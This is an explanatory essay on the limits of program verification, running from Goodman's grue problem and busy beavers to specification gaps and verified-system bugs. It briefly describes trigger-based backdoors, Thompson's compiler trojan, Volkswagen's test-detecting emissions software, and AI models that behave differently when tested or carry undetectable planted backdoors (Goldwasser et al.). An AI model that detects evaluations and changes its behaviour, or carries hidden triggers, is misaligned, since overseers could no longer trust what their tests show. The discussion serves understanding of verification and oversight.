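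The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem about science in his 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. He invented the word "grue" for anything that is green and examined before some chosen future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet the two statements differ about emeralds first examined after the date. A program with a date as its trigger raises the same problem. Until that date, its outputs match those of the faithful program, so they support "this program will always follow its specification" and "this program will follow its specification only until 2031" equally well.

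Goodman argued that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on which words we start from. If we start from "green" and "blue", we have to mention a date to define "grue". But suppose somebody had grown up with "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. They would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen", and would think "green" was the more complicated word.

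Programs raise the same difficulty, because their length depends on the language. In most programming languages, a program that returns n + 1 except at 63 is longer than one that always returns n + 1. But Wolfram's faulty program, written as a Turing machine, has eight rules, as many as each of the nine million correct four-state machines. Wolfram argues that short programs in a well-designed language tend to do what people want, because the designers chose its basic operations to suit human purposes. This is a good reason to expect fewer accidental departures in short programs, but it is less helpful against deliberate ones. A trigger may need only one extra line, and the software in an expensive car can run to 100 million lines, according to Contag and colleagues.

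We may be able to deduce from a program's text what it will do on inputs that nobody has tried, but we may also fail to find a proof. Wolfram gives an example with cellular automata, which are rows of coloured cells in which each cell changes at every step according to its own colour and the colours of its neighbours. He looked for rules that turn any block of n coloured cells into a block of 2n. Some rules work for small n and then fail at n = 14, 24 or 32. Another rule produces irregular-looking patterns and works for every n up to 100,000, but Wolfram has no proof that it works for all larger n.

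Another rule's patterns look just as irregular, but he has an argument that this rule produces a block of the right size for every n, which a record of 100,000 successes could not show. The rule only lets the edge of the pattern stay still or move inwards, so the pattern cannot spread. The edge could stop moving for good only if all the cells inside it became blank, and the rule makes that impossible. The edge therefore eventually moves through the whole irregular region, leaving a block of the right size.

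Wolfram nevertheless concludes that a complete proof of correctness is essentially incompatible with a program doing anything "computationally significant". This seems too strong. His own proof covers a process whose details look unpredictable, and it works because the specification concerns only the final block. Proving that a program meets its specification does not require predicting everything the program does along the way.

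Reading a program's text also may not show whether the program will depart from its specification. No line of the three-state machine's text mentions the trigger, and in Evans's program the line is visible but may never run. The text we read may also differ from what the computer runs. Cohen describes a compiler (a program that translates other programs' text into instructions for the machine) designed by the computer scientist Ken Thompson. When it translates the program that checks users' passwords, it adds a way for Thompson to log in, and when it translates a new version of itself, it adds the code that makes both additions. Reading the password program's text would reveal nothing, because the text contains no trigger. Cohen suggested writing a new password program so different from the original that the compiler would fail to identify it.

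Knowing a program's origin can matter more than knowing its length or its test record. If a competent programmer wrote a routine for adding 1, and had no reason to treat 63 differently from 62, we can reasonably expect it to work at 63. Most human mistakes follow familiar patterns, such as counting one too many, and testers know to look for these. But suppose the author would gain from breaking the specification and knows the tests in advance. A correct program and one that breaks the specification would then both be certain to pass, so passing does not change the odds between them.

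### The Volkswagen emissions software

Regulators of diesel cars were in that situation. In the United States, they measured emissions while the car followed a published sequence of speeds on a dynamometer, a device that holds a car in place while its wheels turn. Some Volkswagen supervisors realised in about 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the stricter limits on nitrogen oxides due in 2007 and attract enough American buyers. Volkswagen admitted this in its 2017 plea agreement with the Department of Justice.

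Their engineers instead wrote software that detected the official test. The car ran in a mode that met the limits during a test and switched to another mode on the road, where it sometimes emitted 35 times the limit. Some engineers objected in the autumn of 2006. At a meeting that November, a supervisor decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

Contag and colleagues worked out the details from the cars' software and from documentation by Bosch, which made the engine computer. When the engine starts, the software checks the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. If all are within certain ranges, it sets a variable to indicate that a test may be under way. It then keeps comparing the distance travelled with the time elapsed.

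The software contains up to seven pairs of curves. Each pair gives the shortest and longest distances the car could have covered at each moment if it were following a particular driving pattern. Several pairs closely match official tests, such as an American one in which the car covers 11 miles in about 31 minutes. Once the car's distance has fallen outside every pair at least once, the software stops treating the drive as a test and switches to road mode. In the general form, T is "the car's distance has fallen outside every pair of curves at least once" and B is the dirtier mode.

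This design errs towards staying in test mode, because a car that switched to road mode during a test would fail it, while one that stayed in test mode on an ordinary journey would only run cleaner than the manufacturer intended. But the cars were not built to spend long periods in test mode, and when parts began to fail in some of them in about 2012, Volkswagen's engineers suspected that this was why. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched when they detected a test. To make detection more reliable, they added a check on the angle of the steering wheel, since nobody turns the wheel during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen installed the new version in existing cars during maintenance, and its employees told customers and regulators that the update was an improvement.

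If regulators had repeated the official test a million times without a failure, the rule of three would have put the failure rate below 3 in a million. That bound would have applied to cars on a dynamometer but not to cars on the road. AI models can also behave differently when they detect a test. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and her colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) can contain a planted trigger that no efficient algorithm can detect.

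The Volkswagen software was discovered because researchers tested cars under other conditions. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars with portable instruments on roads in and around San Diego, Los Angeles and San Francisco. According to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015), one Volkswagen exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. California's regulator then ran more tests and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions.

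In September 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally accused Volkswagen of using illegal software. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 cars in the United States were affected. A week after the accusation, the agency announced that its checks would also screen for such software.

Higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory do not prove that a manufacturer cheated. American rules, for instance, allow software to reduce emission controls when this protects the engine from damage. Courts therefore have to consider why emissions rise as well as by how much. In July 2026, several other large carmakers mostly won the first stage of a British case over similar allegations, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026).

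Examining the software can give more direct evidence. Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searches engine software for pairs of curves that serve as upper and lower limits on distance. It flagged a potential test detector in 406 of the 926 versions they examined, and they estimate that it is at least a hundred times faster than testing a car on a dynamometer. But like Cohen's search for 1234567, it finds only the kind of trigger they already knew about. The Fiat 500X has no such curves, and they found its timer by studying the documentation and code themselves.

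## Real computers are finite, so does undecidability matter in practice?

Undecidability is a result about Turing machines, which have an endless tape, while every real computer has limited memory. For a computer with a fixed amount of memory, a single procedure can, in principle, find out whether any given program will stop, or whether it will ever print FIRE.

### Running a program until it repeats itself

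Suppose a computer has M bits of memory, counting everything it stores, including the program and its current place in it. Each bit is 0 or 1, so the memory has at most 2ᴹ possible states. Suppose also that the run is closed, meaning that nothing from outside affects it once it has started. Each state then determines the next, so if the computer returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same cycle forever.

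We can decide whether the program halts by running it and counting its steps. If it is still running after 2ᴹ steps, it must have been in some state twice, so it will run forever. The same run shows whether the program ever prints FIRE, because once a program returns to an earlier state, it only repeats what it has already done.

When a program reads input while it runs, each state can have several possible successors, and we have to follow all of them. There are still at most 2ᴹ states, so the search must end.

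However, the search may take far too long. A kilobyte of memory has 8,192 bits, which allows about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states. At a billion steps a second, going through them all would take more than 10²⁴⁴⁹ years. In one year at that speed, we could exhaust the states of a computer with only 54 bits of memory. Each further bit doubles the number of states, so even a computer a billion times faster could handle only about 84 bits in a year, while a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 137 billion bits.

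These figures are for the worst case. The summing program, for instance, stops after n passes, however much memory the computer has. But we know that from a proof about the program, and the general procedure gives us no way to tell in advance how long it will take.

### Counting paths and counting states

Programs have too many paths to test for a similar reason. In the 1,000-line program that Symons and Horner describe, each of the 100 branches doubles the number of paths, giving 2¹⁰⁰ in total.

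The number of states grows in the same way when engineers combine components. Ten components with 100 states each have up to 10²⁰ states together, because any state of one can occur with any state of the others. Computer scientists call this the state-explosion problem.

A huge number of paths does not always make a proof long, though. Consider this program, which counts the 1s in a 100-bit number x:

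```
count := 0
if bit 1 of x is 1 then count := count + 1
if bit 2 of x is 1 then count := count + 1
...
if bit 100 of x is 1 then count := count + 1
```

The shorter program also has 2¹⁰⁰ paths, but we can easily prove that count never exceeds 100, because it starts at 0 and each of the 100 branches adds at most 1. The proof covers every path without following any individually.

Model checkers, tools that search a finite system for violations of its specification, also benefit from treating many cases together. According to Symons and Horner, model checkers have verified circuits with at least 10⁵⁰ states. That corresponds to only about 166 bits of memory, but listing the states at a billion a second would take more than 10³³ years. In another case, a model checker found design mistakes in a system meant to protect buildings from earthquakes, including some that would have made the buildings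 less resistant. A later section explains how model checkers work.

### Can anyone verify software that does arithmetic?

Symons and Horner also make the much stronger claim that nobody can completely verify software that has to implement arithmetic, which includes almost all business and scientific software.

The argument concerns the "models" of a specification, which are the collections of objects for which its axioms are true. Robinson arithmetic, for example, is a short list of axioms about adding and multiplying. The ordinary whole numbers are one model. Another consists of the whole numbers and an extra object, ∞, for which ∞ + 1 = ∞. The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem implies that there are infinitely many models with different structures.

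Symons and Horner count a program as satisfying its specification only if every model of the specification corresponds to some model of the program. They argue that each correspondence takes at least some minimum time to check, so checking infinitely many would take forever.

The weak point is the assumption that each model needs its own check. The proof about the summing loop covered infinitely many values of n at once, and a proof can cover infinitely many models in the same way. For example, we can derive 2 + 2 = 4 from the axioms of Robinson arithmetic in a few lines, so it is true in every model, including the one with ∞. Symons and Horner argue that separate checks are needed because programmers make mistakes, so we cannot presume anything about the program. But a proof that starts from the program's text does not presume that the programmer was careful.

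Real computers do not fully implement Robinson arithmetic. Under its axioms, adding 1 never gives 0, and adding 1 to two different numbers gives two different results, which together require infinitely many numbers. On the toy computer whose only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and 3, adding 1 to 3 gives no answer, 3 or 0, depending on the convention, and all three outcomes break the axioms. We can verify this computer's addition completely by checking all 16 sums. 64-bit numbers have too many pairs to check one by one, but a proof can still cover them all.

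Symons and Horner acknowledge that probably no researcher in software verification is pursuing the ideal they rule out. They still conclude that discussions of the ethics of computing should give up the ideal of error-free software. Their argument does not support this conclusion, because it relies on a definition of verification much stricter than the usual one. The summing program does arithmetic, and we have verified it in the usual sense for every input its precondition allows.

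### Every machine with five states

The busy beaver problem measures how hard it is to verify every program of a given size when memory is unlimited. Finding S(5), the length of the longest halting run of any five-state machine, requires determining whether each five-state machine halts.

A five-state machine has ten rules, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each rule either halts the machine or specifies one of two symbols to write, one of two directions to move and one of five states to enter. Each rule therefore has 21 options, so there are 21¹⁰, or 16,679,880,978,201, possible machines.

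Blanchard and colleagues reduced this number to 181,385,789 by filling in rules only when a run required them. They started with an empty rule table and a blank tape. Whenever the machine reached a combination of state and symbol that had no rule, they created a separate machine for each rule that could go there. Machines that differ only in rules they never use therefore count as one.

They then ran a series of deciders on each machine, moving to the next decider whenever one returned UNKNOWN. The machines that halt were comparatively easy, since none takes more than 47,176,870 steps, which a modern computer can run. Proving that the others never halt was harder.

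For this, most of the deciders look for a set of arrangements of the machine and its tape that

- includes the starting arrangement,
- includes the next arrangement after each of its members, and
- includes no arrangement in which the machine halts.

If such a set exists, the machine can never leave it and so never halts. For example, suppose a machine writes a 1, moves right and stays in state A whenever it reads a blank cell in state A. The row of 1s keeps growing, so no arrangement repeats and the simple decider from the first section answers UNKNOWN. But the set we need does exist. It contains every arrangement in which the machine is in state A and the cell under its head and all cells further right are blank. The machine starts in this set and each step keeps it there, so it never halts.

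The set is an invariant, like the one in the summing proof. It may contain arrangements that the machine never reaches, and allowing these often makes the set simple enough to find. But if a decider makes the set too large, it may include a halting arrangement, and the decider then has to return UNKNOWN even if the machine runs forever.

One method of this kind settled more than 99.87% of the machines that were not simple loops. It came from a program that Georgi Georgiev, an amateur researcher known online as Skelet, published in 2003. His program left 43 machines unsettled, but its about 6,000 lines of undocumented code made the results hard for others to trust. Brady's 1983 proof of the value for four-state machines had a similar weakness, because he examined the last machines through long printouts and reported that he had satisfied himself that none would stop.

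The Coq proof of the five-state value removed this kind of doubt, because it established that the list of machines was complete and the deciders were correct. It also means we can find out whether any five-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for 47,176,870 steps, because a machine that hasn't halted by then never will.

### Six states and Antihydra

The same approach would work for six-state machines if we knew S(6), but nobody could run a machine for that many steps. BusyBeaverWiki gives a lower bound built from three towers of powers, each of the form 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10 and so on. The first tower is about eight tens high. Its value is the height of the second tower, and the second tower's value is the height of the third. S(6) is larger than the value of the third tower. Even to show that some six-state machines halt, researchers therefore have to prove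 rules that let them skip enormous numbers of steps.

In May 2023, contributors had listed 1,458,704 six-state machines whose halting was undecided. BusyBeaverWiki gives the count as 1,326 at the end of 2025 and 608 on 30 October 2026. Part of the drop comes from counting machines only once if the answer for one implies the answer for another. Counted separately, 1,303 machines remained in October. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly news page, attributes much of the faster progress in September 2026 to AI solvers. For seven states, nearly 12.8 million machines are still undecided.

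Antihydra is among the 608. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* gives a short program that halts exactly when Antihydra does:

```
h := 8
c := 0
while c is not -1 do
    if h is even then c := c + 2
    else c := c - 1
    h := h + h/2, rounded down
```

The values of h begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90. The first three are even, so c rises to 6. Then 27 lowers it to 5, and 40 and 60 raise it to 9. The program halts only if, at some point, the values so far include more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

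If each h were odd or even with equal probability, independently of the others, c would go up by 2 half the time and down by 1 half the time. We could then calculate the probability P(c) that it ever reaches −1 from its current value:

P(c) = ½P(c + 2) + ½P(c − 1), with P(−1) = 1

P(c) = rᶜ⁺¹, where r = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618

At the start, when c is 0, the probability of ever halting would be about 62%. But contributors have followed the program for 2³⁸ rounds, about 275 billion, and by then c was above 137 billion. For a c that large, the formula gives a probability of less than one in 10 to the power of 28 billion.

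Busy beaver researchers call such machines "probviously" non-halting, a blend of "probably" and "obviously". The belief is reasonable but unproven. The values of h are not random, since each one determines the next, and nobody has proved that odd and even values will stay roughly balanced. Researchers also expect some six-state machines to halt, on similar grounds, but have not been able to follow them to the end.

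The Collatz conjecture raises the same difficulty. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 5, this gives 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Both problems repeat a simple calculation that depends on whether a number is odd or even, and in both it is hard to say anything about the pattern of odd and even numbers far ahead. A proof for one would not automatically settle the other.

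Neither problem has been solved. The closest recent result on Collatz, released by Lech Mazur in September 2026 and checked in Lean, shows that a fixed positive fraction of starting numbers quickly reach 1. ProofAtlas, the site that hosts the proof, lists the full conjecture as open.

We can easily determine what Antihydra does on a real computer. Since h grows by about half in each round, a kilobyte can hold it for only about 14,000 rounds. We can run these in an instant and see that the program runs out of memory without c reaching −1. This takes far fewer than 10²⁴⁶⁶ steps, but the result applies only to that computer and leaves open whether the program would halt with more memory.

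### Machines that set theory cannot settle

The usual axioms may be too weak to settle whether Antihydra halts. If ZF is consistent, it cannot settle whether a 215-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF halts. This is the smallest machine known to have that property. BusyBeaverWiki lists the record as 643 states in July 2024 and 432 in August 2025. Four improvements in October 2026, several made with the help of AI models, brought it down to 215, with a proof checked in Rocq.

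If ZF is consistent, it also cannot prove the value of S(215). Aaronson explains why in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, using the 643-state machine that held the record at the time. If ZF could prove the value of S(643), it could also prove that this machine runs for more steps than that, by tracing the run step by step. ZF could then prove that the machine never halts, and therefore that ZF is consistent, which ZF cannot prove about itself.

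The five-state proof can be carried out in ZF, so the first value that ZF cannot prove lies between S(6) and S(215). After the large new lower bound for S(6) in 2025, Aaronson suggested that the first unprovable value might come as early as seven, eight or nine states. This is a guess, because a machine can run for an extremely long time before halting and still be easy to reason about.

We cannot tell from a machine's size which axioms are needed to prove that it never halts. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on Mastodon, describes a 192-state machine from November 2026 that halts only if New Foundations, an alternative set theory, is inconsistent. ZF can prove that New Foundations is consistent, and therefore that this machine never halts, so the machine does not improve the record for ZF.

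Whether a machine halts can also be very hard to settle even though a proof exists. In *Three announcements* (2016), Aaronson reported a 744-state machine, built with Yuri Matiyasevich and Stefan O'Rear, that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 with consequences for how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In September 2026 the mathematician Joseph Shunia presented a 120-state machine with the same property.

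For two months, nobody knew whether Shunia's machine would ever halt. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The machine therefore runs forever. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and has passed several independent checks. An attempt to rewrite it as ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages.

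The proof also settles whether the 744-state machine halts, along with any other program that searches for a counterexample to the same hypothesis. It does not settle Antihydra or the 215-state machine, and it gives no procedure for deciding new machines.

### What a memory limit changes

ZF cannot settle whether the 215-state machine halts, but it can if we cut the machine's tape to a fixed length. The run must then halt, reach the end of the tape or repeat an earlier configuration, and the finite run up to that point proves which of these happens. The only remaining problem is that the proof may be too long for anybody to write down.

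Faster methods can help, but none can always be much faster than running the program. Suppose a decider H could tell whether any given program would stop within a trillion steps when run on its own text, and always answered within half a trillion steps. We could build a new Contrary that runs H on Contrary's own text and does the opposite of what H predicts, so H would be wrong about Contrary. If H outputs "stops in time", Contrary loops forever. Otherwise, Contrary stops after little more than half a trillion steps, well within the limit.

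The same argument applies to memory. A decider that is right about every program that fits in M bits must sometimes use about M bits itself. So the self-reference in Turing's proof still has consequences for finite computers, but they now concern the resources a decider needs.

The problem is undecidable again if we want a guarantee that holds however much memory the computer has. Programmers may want such a guarantee, because they rarely know how much memory a program will have. If a program prints FIRE when its memory is unlimited, it does so after finitely many steps, using finitely many bits, so it also prints FIRE on some finite computer. Asking whether a program prints FIRE on any finite computer is therefore the same as asking whether it does so with unlimited memory, and no procedure can answer that for every program.

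Somebody who has to approve arbitrary programs cannot use a check that takes 10²⁴⁴⁹ years, so they are no better off than if no check existed. They need either a method that is allowed to answer "unknown" or programs whose structure makes a proof short, like the program that counts 1s.

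## What does a proof leave open when the specification is wrong or incomplete?

A proof relates two formal texts, the program and the specification, and cannot show whether the specification describes what people want. A short proof can mean that the program has a simple structure, but it can also mean that the specification requires too little. Even for sorting a list of numbers, where everyone agrees on the right result, writing a good specification takes several attempts.

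### Specifying a sorting program

Suppose we require only that the output be in order, meaning that no number is larger than the one after it. This program meets the specification:

```
Sort(list):
    return the empty list
```

An empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order, so the proof takes one line.

We can add that the output must contain the same numbers as the input. If this means only that every number in one list appears somewhere in the other, a program is still allowed to turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3, losing a duplicate. We have to require that each number appear equally often in both lists. The specification then allows exactly one output for each input, because a collection of numbers has only one sorted order.

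A program proved to sort employees by age can still put two people aged 30 in either order. Someone who had already sorted the list by name may want those two to stay in alphabetical order, and would have to add this to the specification.

So far, the specification covers only the list that the program returns. A program could meet it by trying every arrangement until it found one in order. It would always stop with the right answer, but 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, and trying them all at a billion a second would take 77 years. The specification therefore also needs to limit running time, and probably memory.

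A program could also sort the list correctly and send a copy to a stranger. Even if the specification forbade it to send anything, its running time could still reveal something about a confidential list. Insertion sort, for example, moves each number left past the larger ones before it. On 1,000 different numbers, it makes 999 comparisons if they are already in order and 499,500 if they are in reverse order, so anyone who can time the program learns something about their order. To prevent this, the specification would have to require that running time not depend on the order of the list, which is a requirement about how different runs compare.

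### Four gaps

A wrong specification may require too much or too little. If a sorting specification says each number must be "smaller than the next number" instead of "no larger than the next number", no program can meet it for the list 3, 1, 3, and we notice the mistake when the proof fails. Requiring too little is a harder mistake to notice because it makes the proof easier. In an extreme case, the precondition contradicts itself, as in "n is above 10 and below 5". No input satisfies it, so every program meets the specification.

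A specification may also be incomplete, like the ones that did not mention running time or leaks. Symons and Horner count only a failure to satisfy the specification as an error. They illustrate the consequences with a requirement to cut a piece of wood, which both a saw and a stick of dynamite would meet. For the same reason, a proof does not rule out a trigger for behaviour that the specification leaves out. The computer scientist W. D. Maurer expected the bugs in verified programs to come from such omissions. His example, in a letter in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (Communications of the ACM, 1979), was a program that sends out a cheque for $0.00 because nobody had specified that it should not.

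A proof can also fall short because it relies on a false model of the program's surroundings. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, imagined an airport control tower program that clears an aircraft to land once the previous one has left the runway. We can prove from the program's text that it gives the right instructions, but safe landings also depend on the sensors, the radio, the pilots' obedience and the absence of aircraft that are not using the system. A proof of safe landings has to make assumptions about all of these, and we learn little from it about a real airport where an assumption is false.

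A proof also leaves open properties that nobody can state formally, such as "does no harm". Whether a program does harm depends on more than the function it computes, so this is not a behavioural property in the sense of Rice's theorem. For example, the same chemical recipe may help both a pharmacist and a poisoner. A formal version would need a definition of harm and a model of everything the program's outputs might affect. Honest advice, fair decisions and many other properties people care about most present similar difficulties. Melo and colleagues' argument about AI systems started from a "judge" that recognises every unacceptable output, but nobody knows how to write such a judge for these properties.

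In practice, people replace a property like "does no harm" with one they can state precisely, such as "never outputs the genome of a virus on this list". A program can check this by comparing sequences. But the specification is incomplete as a statement of "does no harm" because it doesn't cover viruses missing from the list.

### Bugs in three verified systems

Some evidence about where these gaps occur comes from distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate, often by keeping copies of the same data so that the service survives if one fails. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose developers had proved important parts correct. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code and documentation and by running the systems with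 simulated network and disk faults.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disks and users | 11 | The server deletes its old backup before the new one is safely on disk, so a crash in between loses data |
| Specification | 2 | A check meant to confirm that a photo has arrived looks at the accompanying post instead |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reports success although the program searching for a proof has crashed |

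The researchers found no bugs in the verified systems' protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate their work, even though they searched specifically for them during a study that took more than eight months. In one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, they found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. The numbers are not directly comparable, because the unverified systems are larger and have many more users to report bugs. Still, the long search makes it likely that the proofs had prevented such bugs.

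Most of the bugs came from false assumptions about the verified code's environment. Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them, so a duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one. Verdi's proof did not cover memory use, and one crash occurred in code generated from the verified part. A function called itself once for every request that a lagging server had missed, and it ran out of memory after more than 500,000 requests.

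IronFleet's specification was incomplete. A client might send "add 1" to a counter, receive no reply and send the request again. If the first request did arrive, the server should ignore the second. IronFleet's program did ignore it, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off this protection, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not count it as a bug, because their definition of correctness did not include this guarantee. They added a comment to the code to warn others.

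The most alarming bug was in a tool that ran IronFleet's verifier on each file. The tool read the verifier's summary, which listed no errors, but not the next message, which reported that the prover had crashed. Whenever the prover crashed this way, the tool accepted any program, even one containing a false assertion.

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof to guarantee what it appears to guarantee, including the specification, the proof checker, the compiler and the model of the hardware. The 16 bugs were in the components next to the verified code, which are a small part of the trusted base and typically have only a few hundred lines. The study did not look for bugs in the operating system, the hardware or the core of the verifier, so it does not show that those parts are reliable.

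Sometimes engineers verify only a design, and programmers then write the code separately. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, by Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, discusses bugs in programs based on Raft, the protocol that Verdi also uses. Antithesis points out that Raft's formal specification is incomplete, and that the programs are only as reliable as their programmers' assumptions. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but Fonseca and colleagues' findings support it.

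### The attack on WPA2

WPA2 is a standard for encrypting traffic between a wireless device and an access point. When a device joins the network, the two exchange four messages, called the four-way handshake, to agree on a fresh key. In 2005 John Mitchell and other researchers published a proof that the key stays secret and that each side can be sure of the other's identity. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven showed how an attacker could still decrypt some of the traffic.

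The device installs the key after receiving the third message, and numbers the packets it sends from then on. It encrypts each packet with a stream of bits computed from the key and the packet's number. If the device's fourth message doesn't arrive, the access point sends the third message again. Many devices then reinstalled the key and restarted the numbering, so they encrypted new packets with streams they had already used. An attacker could cause this by blocking the fourth message.

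Reusing a stream is dangerous because an attacker who knows one message can work out another encrypted with the same stream. The device encrypts a message by flipping each bit where the stream has a 1. With the stream 0101, the message 1100 becomes 1001, and the message 0111 becomes 0010. Suppose the attacker sees both encrypted messages and knows that the first was 1100, perhaps because it is a standard greeting. The positions where 1100 and 1001 differ reveal the stream, 0101, and flipping the same positions in 0010 gives the other message, 0111.

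The attacker never learns the key, so the 2005 theorem remains true. The theorem's model of the handshake left out key installation, so the specification did not require a device to install each key only once. Updates fixed the problem by preventing devices from installing the same key again.

### The dispute over program proofs

Computer scientists and philosophers had argued about the gap between proofs and working software long before these discoveries. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) predicted that program verification was bound to fail. They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because other mathematicians have read the proof, explained it in their own words and used the result elsewhere. This process also finds mistakes, though sometimes slowly. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood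 for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought proofs about programs were so long and dull that nobody would ever read them.

They also argued that because people's requirements are informal and programs are formal, the step from one to the other must be informal, and no proof can check it. Real specifications are often long and peculiar. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, used more than 3,000 pay rates. When a program fails during development, people may change either the program or the specification to fit the other. The two are then no longer independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that either is right.

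Several readers took up this point in letters published in Communications of the ACM that November. Joshua Turner, who worked at an insurance company, argued that a specification precise enough for a computer to use is itself a program of about the same size, with the same kinds of mistakes. A verifier could then show only that two programs agree. This is plausible for a payroll with 3,000 rates, but much less so for sorting. "The output is in order and contains each number as often as the input does" is far shorter than a fast sorting program, and people can understand it without knowing how the program works.

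Richard Hill, who had spent ten years on statistical software, thought that wrong specifications were a more urgent problem than programs that failed to meet them. He cited a survey of 69 organisations, which spent 48% of their staff's time maintaining and improving existing software. Of that time, 40% went on improvements users had asked for and only 17% on emergency fixes and routine debugging. A request can reflect a change in users' needs rather than a mistake in the original specification, but a proof that the program met that specification would not have prevented either kind of request.

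Maurer conceded that nobody can prove what users want, but replied that checking a program against its specification is still necessary, even if checking the specification is a separate, informal task. Leslie Lamport, another defender of verification, compared testing programs to testing theorems of geometry on a few diagrams, which was all geometers could do before they had proofs.

The objection that nobody would read the proofs has become weaker since 1979. A proof assistant checks every step, so people only need to read the specification and have reason to trust the checker. Many people use the same checker and can examine it, much as mathematicians examine a proof. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) argued in *Social processes, program verification and all that* that formal verification is compatible with the social process described in the 1979 paper. De Millo and colleagues had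 also predicted that no verifier would ever approve a complex real-life program, but researchers have since verified the seL4 operating-system kernel and the CompCert compiler. A colleague of the computer scientist Harry Lewis accused the 1979 paper of "polemical overreach", and Lipton, who co-wrote it, discussed the charge in a blog post, *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019).

In *Program Verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer attacked verification on different grounds. He distinguished algorithms, which are abstract and which we can reason about with certainty, from programs, which cause physical machines to do things. He concluded that verification could not guarantee a program's performance even in theory, because our knowledge of physical machines is always uncertain.

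The mathematician Jon Barwise reviewed the resulting controversy in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), where he quoted Hoare's claim that we can in principle deduce all the consequences of executing a program from its text. Fetzer's argument refutes this claim if we take it literally, since we cannot learn from a program's text whether a chip will overheat. But Fetzer's conclusion needed a stronger premise, that a useful guarantee has to be absolutely certain.

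Defenders of verification replied that no applied science meets that standard. Bevier, Smith and Young, whose letter Barwise discusses, argued that a physical logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that the difference hardly matters. Barwise thought Fetzer distinguished clearly enough between a computer and a mathematical model of it, while Fetzer's opponents sometimes confused the two. But he did not share Fetzer's pessimism. If a model fits, a theorem about it gives us good reason to expect the real object to behave accordingly, and models of computers fit unusually well because people designed the computers. McCarthy likewise called program verification a branch of applied mathematics, and said we would be much better off if programs usually failed to meet their specifications because of machine faults.

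These replies work well for logic gates, but they depend on having a good model. Ladkin discusses the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's argument that every model must leave out some details to capture regularities. The details left out of a chip model rarely affect the result. Nobody has a comparably reliable model of a human body, and a proof about a program's effects on people may need one.

### Models of physical and biological harm

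Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, applies this point to proposals for proving that AI systems are safe, such as that of Dalrymple, Skalse et al. (2024), which relies on a formal safety specification and a model of the world. One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a verification tool to check the lander's software for internal faults, but this did not prove that the lander would reach the ground safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it.

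Biological harm is much harder to model. Suppose we want to prove that a machine for making DNA will never produce a harmful sequence. Dickson argues that precisely predicting how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one exceptionally simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require detailed measurements to start from. After several years of work, a team that included Google researchers had mapped one millionth of a human brain, and the data filled 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic similarly estimates that proving the DNA machine safe would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

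Even with a correct proof about a machine's design, a buyer would have to find out whether the physical machine matches that design, including its wiring, and whether it has any hidden changes.

Critics of Dickson's argument replied that the proposals are often narrower than this. Guaranteeing that a machine cannot make certain known pathogens requires a list of sequences and a model of the machine, but does not require simulating bodies. This answers the objection for known pathogens but not for a new virus, since we would need some way to recognise a harmful sequence that nobody has listed.

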